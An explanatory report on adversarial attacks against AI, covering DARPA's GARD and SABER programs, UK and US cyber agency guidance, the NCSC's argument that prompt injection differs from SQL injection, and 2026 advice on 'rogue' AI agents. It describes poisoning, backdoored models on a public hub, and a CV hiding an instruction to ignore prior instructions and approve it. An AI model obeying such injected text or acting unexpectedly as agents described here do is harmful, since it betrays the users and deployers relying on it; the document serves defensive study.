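*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes GARD's seventh evaluation, in which an object detector looked for vehicles and pedestrians in scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator. The attacker could fill a rectangle in the scene with any pattern, however conspicuous. The evaluators added the pattern digitally to the finished image. In the paper's own experiments, the simulator rendered the pattern as part of the scene, so weather and nearby objects affected how it looked. The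 GARD test was therefore easier for the attacker than using a real poster beside a road would be. DARPA had planned at least one physical-world evaluation in each phase, so this one may not be typical.

In March 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said that some of the program's tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the US military. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the program was ending. Turek called GARD's defences "state-of-the-art", which compares them with other defences but doesn't show how well they met DARPA's own targets.

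The software transfer had already begun in 2023, when Two Six Technologies, the company behind Armory, copied the code to start a version within the AI office's testing project, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). Two Six Technologies' *Armory open-source strategy* sets out a plan for this version to replace the original. JATIC also has a tool called HEART, which its *Introduction to HEART* describes as a curated subset of ART. So the best-documented part of the transfer is tools for testing how vulnerable a model is, which are useful even if nobody has a good defence.

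### How likely Draper thought attacks were

In about early 2022, Federal News Network asked Draper whether such attacks had actually happened. He pointed to MITRE's website and said there "aren't very many" known cases, most of them mischief. His answer fairly reflects MITRE's catalogue at the time but isn't independent evidence.

About a year later he told ZDNet that there was very little adversarial AI in practice, but that it would grow as AI became more valuable and widespread. For the time being, he said, bad actors would find ordinary cyberattacks easier, because they are familiar and many companies still defend against them poorly. As those defences improved, attackers would have more reason to target the AI. This forecast is plausible, and it explains how someone could take the threat seriously while knowing of few cases. He worried most about a city full of self-driving cars that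 someone had learned to defeat.

On the Open Source Initiative podcast, he went further and said that as early as 2017, malware makers had fooled a company's AI-based detector and then attacked the company's customers. The transcript gives the company's name as "Syvance", presumably a mishearing of Cylance. If so, his account conflicts with NIST's, which attributes that attack to researchers.

### From the testbed to the battlefield

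DARPA returned to the subject in 2025 with Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). The program aims to build a red team that can attack military AI systems under realistic conditions, starting with self-driving ground vehicles and drones that could be in service within one to three years. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says that most demonstrations so far took place in laboratories, where researchers had complete control of the data and access to the model's inner workings. The program page, DARPA's *SABER*, says that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

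That admission came a year after GARD's tools went to the Pentagon. GARD's researchers could measure how far an attack reduced a model's accuracy, but a drop in accuracy does not necessarily make a mission fail. A ground vehicle may also have radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and satellite positioning, so it might drive on safely after its camera misreads an object. But a small error in an early step could also disrupt every later one. Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages SABER, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model" at the expense of the sensors, data links and surroundings.

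GARD also did not specify how an attacker would get close enough to act. SABER's red team can combine physical tricks and adversarial inputs with hacking and electronic warfare, such as interfering with a sensor's signal, as long as the attack makes the AI fail. Ordinary cyberattacks that don't cause such a failure are out of scope. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) also excludes language models, so the program will produce few findings about prompt injection.

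The new program does put a price on attacks. As set out by Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, the red team's effectiveness is

*R* = 1 / (*θ*ₚ*P* + *θ*ₜ*T* + *θ*꜀*C*).

Here *P* is the target's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, and *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1. The weights *θ* add up to 1. If an attack halves a vehicle's average speed, so that *P* = 0.5, and *T* = 0.4, *C* = 0.3 and the weights are equal, then *R* is 2.5. If the team learns to do the same damage in half the time, *R* rises to 3, the 20% improvement that Bastian expects by the third of four experiments in each exercise. Because *R* rises as the red team gets more skilled, a higher score does not mean that the vehicle has become more vulnerable. Nor does *R* measure whether an enemy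 would choose to attack.

SABER was still at an early stage in 2026. DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract in February, and *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reported that more awards might follow. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The plan allows four months for preparation, nine for ground vehicles and nine for drones, with the rest of the two years for writing up. If DARPA has kept to that timetable since the awards, the ground-vehicle tests should be under way at the end of the year. DARPA has yet to publish any results.

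## What do the British and American cyber agencies tell developers to guard against?

The British and American cyber agencies write advice for companies that already sell AI products and have to rely on existing defences. Their main joint document is *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which Britain's NCSC and America's CISA published with 21 other agencies in November 2023. The signatories came from 18 countries, among them France, Germany, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and South Korea, and the American ones included the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies contributed, including some of the firms that the guidelines advise.

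The agencies define AML as exploiting "fundamental vulnerabilities in ML components, including hardware, software, workflows and supply chains". The attacker may degrade a model's predictions, perform unauthorised actions or extract sensitive details of the model. This definition is wider than NIST's. It seems to include a saved model file that runs malicious code when opened, a flaw that NIST left out of the 2025 edition of its taxonomy. The breadth does little harm in guidelines, because developers have to deal with ordinary hacking as well as attacks specific to ML. But when a cyber agency warns about AML, it may partly mean ordinary hacking.

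### Four stages and several attackers

The guidelines cover a product's design, development, deployment and operation. The agencies rarely describe who they expect the attacker to be, but many of their measures make sense only against a particular kind of attacker.

| Stage | One measure | Attacker it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Restrict the actions that a model's output can trigger, such as changing files, if necessary with fail-safes outside the AI | Someone who can steer the model, for example by prompt injection, but can't reach the files directly |
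| Development | Get models, data and software from verified suppliers, and keep a known good version to go back to | A corrupt supplier, or an intruder who tampers with a component before release |
| Deployment | Put controls on the query interface to detect attempts to extract confidential information | A customer with query access who wants to copy the model or recover its training data |
| Operation | Log inputs and look for adversarial ones, including images made to exploit automatic cropping or resizing | Someone who controls the inputs and knows, or guesses, how the system prepares them |

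The agencies write that the sophistication and methods of an attack "will vary depending on the adversary". They don't single out one kind of attacker, and they leave each organisation to read the guidelines alongside its own threat profile.

The British and American agencies' guidelines say that sensitive data may make a system a more valuable target, and that some threats may grow as attackers come to see AI systems as valuable targets and use AI to automate their own work. They treat a risk as critical when a compromise could cause, for example, widespread physical damage, a significant loss of business or a leak of confidential data. Because this test depends on how bad the damage would be, a hospital could correctly rank an attack as critical even if nobody has carried it out outside a laboratory. The guidelines describe no real attacks, though they refer readers to MITRE's ATLAS.

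Small companies are badly placed to make this judgement, because a firm that rents a language model from a larger one usually can't inspect the training data or test the model thoroughly. The agencies recognise this and want providers of AI components to take responsibility for the security of customers further down the supply chain, and to tell those customers about any remaining risks.

### Why most of the advice is ordinary security

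The agencies mostly recommend measures that would suit any software company, such as keeping offline backups, controlling access, checking suppliers, planning for incidents, and installing updates automatically. The rest of their advice applies only to machine learning. They suggest considering adversarial training, watching for adversarial inputs, and checking user feedback before it becomes training data. They also advise developers to test a major update to a model as they would a new version, because changes to data or prompts can alter how the system behaves.

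The balance of the advice is weak evidence that the agencies expect attackers to rely on ordinary hacking, though they may. They aligned the guidelines with existing NCSC and NIST guidance on software development, so much of the ordinary security advice would probably have been there whatever they thought about attackers. Ordinary security also helps against AML, since an intruder who steals a model file can then attack the model with full knowledge of it, as the red team did in MITRE's Azure case. At the London launch, according to the news site The Record, a panel of experts worried most about threats such as model inversion, in which an attacker retrieves sensitive training data from a trained model.

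A likelier explanation is that the agencies recommended what they knew to work. Britain's NCSC had earlier warned in its *Principles for the security of machine learning* that many academic defences "may be imperfect, or untested outside of the research domain", and said that it would therefore concentrate on pragmatic measures.

The NCSC's revised edition, *Machine learning principles*, suggests relying on techniques for finding poisoned samples only as a last resort, when a developer can't gather more trustworthy data. Researchers have tested these techniques mainly in academia. To guard against malicious insiders, a company that can't vet the people who label its data can split the dataset so that no labeller has access to all of it. For testing, the NCSC lists several free tools, including those from DARPA's GARD program.

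The NCSC also asks designers how they would notice a sudden rise in a model's error rate and what its effects would be, whether the cause was an attack, unfamiliar data or a gradual change in the data. A bank that answers those questions has partly prepared for evasion without having to estimate how likely it is. The approach works less well against an attacker who needs only one wrong decision, because a backdoor that lets through a single fraudulent payment would hardly change the error rate.

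### Keeping attackers in the dark

One of the NCSC's principles is to minimise an adversary's knowledge, which the agency describes on a scale from "open box" to "closed box". These terms correspond to NIST's white-box and black-box. Under this principle, a company should check whether the details in its research, marketing material or even privacy policy would help someone plan an attack before it publishes them. For example, if a company announces that it built its product on a particular open-source model, an attacker can develop an attack on the public model and then try it on the product.

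Once the system is in use, the NCSC also advises giving ordinary users the answer they need without the underlying scores, and reserving fuller output for trusted maintainers. Users who need the scores could get them at lower accuracy or a slower rate. The NCSC cites the Proofpoint case in ATLAS, where exposed scores made the attack possible.

This advice assumes that extra work might deter an attacker. The NCSC concedes that some attacks need only the model's final answer, and that details of many models are already public because the field began in academia. Secrecy helps even less against the attacker DARPA called "blind", who uses adversarial examples made for another model. Withholding scores is still worthwhile because most users would never miss them and the attacker must use more difficult methods.

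Secrecy also conflicts with the NCSC's aim of having developers share what they learn from attacks, if possible as ATLAS case studies. Future attackers can learn from these case studies too. The NCSC believes developers can usually remove the most sensitive details and still share enough to help others.

### Attack classes, suppliers and a British code

A later NCSC paper sorts attacks into seven classes, according to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*. An attacker might probe a model to characterise it, invert it to recover training data, poison that data, or train a model maliciously. The other three classes are manipulating a model's inputs, tampering with its stored files and attacking the hardware it runs on. The NCSC matches each class to one or more of eight attacker goals, which include wasting the victim's resources, embedding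 hidden behaviour and gaining access to the wider system.

Here the NCSC limits AML to weaknesses specific to the architecture, training or operation of machine-learning models. This definition is narrower than the 2023 one and closer to NIST's, though it still covers hardware. The NCSC's view of the defences has barely changed. It considers standard security controls the foundation, but says these weaknesses often require dedicated defences that are not yet mature or widely deployed. It also wants more research on hardware attacks and malicious training.

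Suppliers have also received more attention. In October 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, released guidance on AI supply chains with agencies from seven other countries. The NCSC and the NSA took part, but CISA is not listed among the agencies. The guidance covers training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services. Any of these may already contain a vulnerability when the developer receives it, so an attacker can succeed even if the developer's own network is secure.

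The NCSC's principles give the example of researchers who altered a language model to give false output, then uploaded it to a public model hub disguised as a clean copy of another popular model. This is stronger evidence than a laboratory test because it showed that the disguise was possible on a real hub, but it isn't evidence that criminals have done the same.

The British government has also issued an AI Cyber Security Code of Practice. Its *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* lists the NCSC's principles and the 2023 guidelines among its references. The European standards body ETSI has published a technical specification based on the code, TS 104 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. A buyer can write these requirements into a contract more easily than the NCSC's principles, which the NCSC says are neither a checklist nor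 a way of grading a system.

### Is prompt injection like SQL injection?

NIST likens prompt injection to SQL injection because in both attacks a system treats data as commands. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, calls the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which the agency published in December 2025. David C had noticed that many security professionals with web application experience misunderstood prompt injection because they assumed it was the same sort of problem as SQL injection.

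SQL injection works when a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a database command. Developers prevent it with parameterised queries, which send the database a command with a blank in it and the visitor's text separately. The database treats that text as a value for the blank, even if it looks like a command.

A language model has no separate place for the visitor's text. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. Suppose a recruiter's system tells a model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. Developers can make the attack harder by marking the CV as data or training the model to give priority to their own instructions, but neither method guarantees that the model will ignore the hidden line. David C therefore thinks there is a "good chance" that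 nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a security term for a program tricked into using its special privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so they have to limit what it can do when it is tricked.

David C advises developers to assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker, and to restrict its actions with ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. One rule David C recommends is to reduce the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then summarise it but could not search the user's files, even if the email told it to. A developer who took the SQL comparison literally would instead look for the equivalent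 of a parameterised query, or buy a product that claimed to provide one, and then give the model whatever access the job required.

The rule has a drawback, because people want assistants that act on their email. David C says that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

The NCSC used to have more confidence in filtering. In its principles, it suggested restricting or filtering what users could type, while admitting that this would not eliminate attacks. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword the instruction in endless ways, and against vendors who promise to "stop" prompt injection. Monitoring is still worthwhile because an attacker will probably need several attempts, and failed attempts to use a tool may reveal the attack.

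In practice NIST and the NCSC disagree less than the title of David C's article suggests. NIST uses the comparison with SQL injection to explain how the attack works, and it too advises developers to design applications assuming that prompt injection will sometimes succeed. David C is mainly warning web developers who hear "SQL injection" and expect a similar cure. David C predicts that no such cure will come, based on how language models work now, but this is not a proof. Still, anyone releasing a product today has to use today's models, so they have good reason to follow the advice even if the prediction turns out to be wrong.

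SQL injection is not a very comforting precedent. It became known in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches before better defaults made it rare. David C fears that a similar wave of breaches could follow as companies add generative AI to most of their applications. As evidence that the threat already exists, David C cites regular reports of attacks and the decision by OWASP, a software-security foundation, to rank prompt injection first among the attacks that developers of language-model applications should consider, but neither the reports nor the ranking shows how many people have suffered losses.

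### Agents that misbehave without an attacker

On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents, written with the NSA, the NCSC and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada and New Zealand. According to New Zealand's agency, NCSC-NZ, the guidance covers risks from the agents' own behaviour as well as threats to them. The 2023 guidelines had already mentioned AI components that behave unexpectedly, but focused mainly on attackers.

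According to the company TinyFish, the agencies advise that, until standards and evaluation methods mature, organisations should assume agents "may behave unexpectedly" and put containing and reversing damage ahead of efficiency gains. The law firm A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* says the agencies also recommend starting with lower-risk tasks.

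They also question whether an organisation needs an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) suggests considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), however, says agents can automate tasks that are repetitive, well-defined and low-risk. Ordinary software can often do such work too, so a company that followed all this advice might use few agents.

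In August the NCSC urged companies to run AI agents in sandboxes (closed-off environments), supervise them and tightly control their access, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. In October NIST, CISA and the NSA listed ten practices for handling "rogue" agents, from preparing for an incident to reporting one, according to Townsend (2026) in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

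Many of these controls work whether or not there is an attacker. An agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it by mistake or on a stranger's instructions. The cause matters more when investigators are working out what went wrong, because an instruction someone planted in a web page may still be there for the next agent to read.

### Which documents bind anyone?

None of this guidance binds a private developer by itself. NIST calls its taxonomy "voluntary guidelines", and the October practices and the UK code are also voluntary. The agencies that issued the 2023 guidelines only recommend them, and disclaim liability for any harm from using them. The ETSI specification has no legal force of its own, although a law, a regulator or a customer's contract could require it.

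NIST's planned security controls for AI could have more force within the US government, because federal agencies already have to apply controls from NIST's general catalogue to their own information systems. In August 2025 NIST proposed a series of "control overlays", which adapt the controls in that catalogue to particular uses of AI, including agents.
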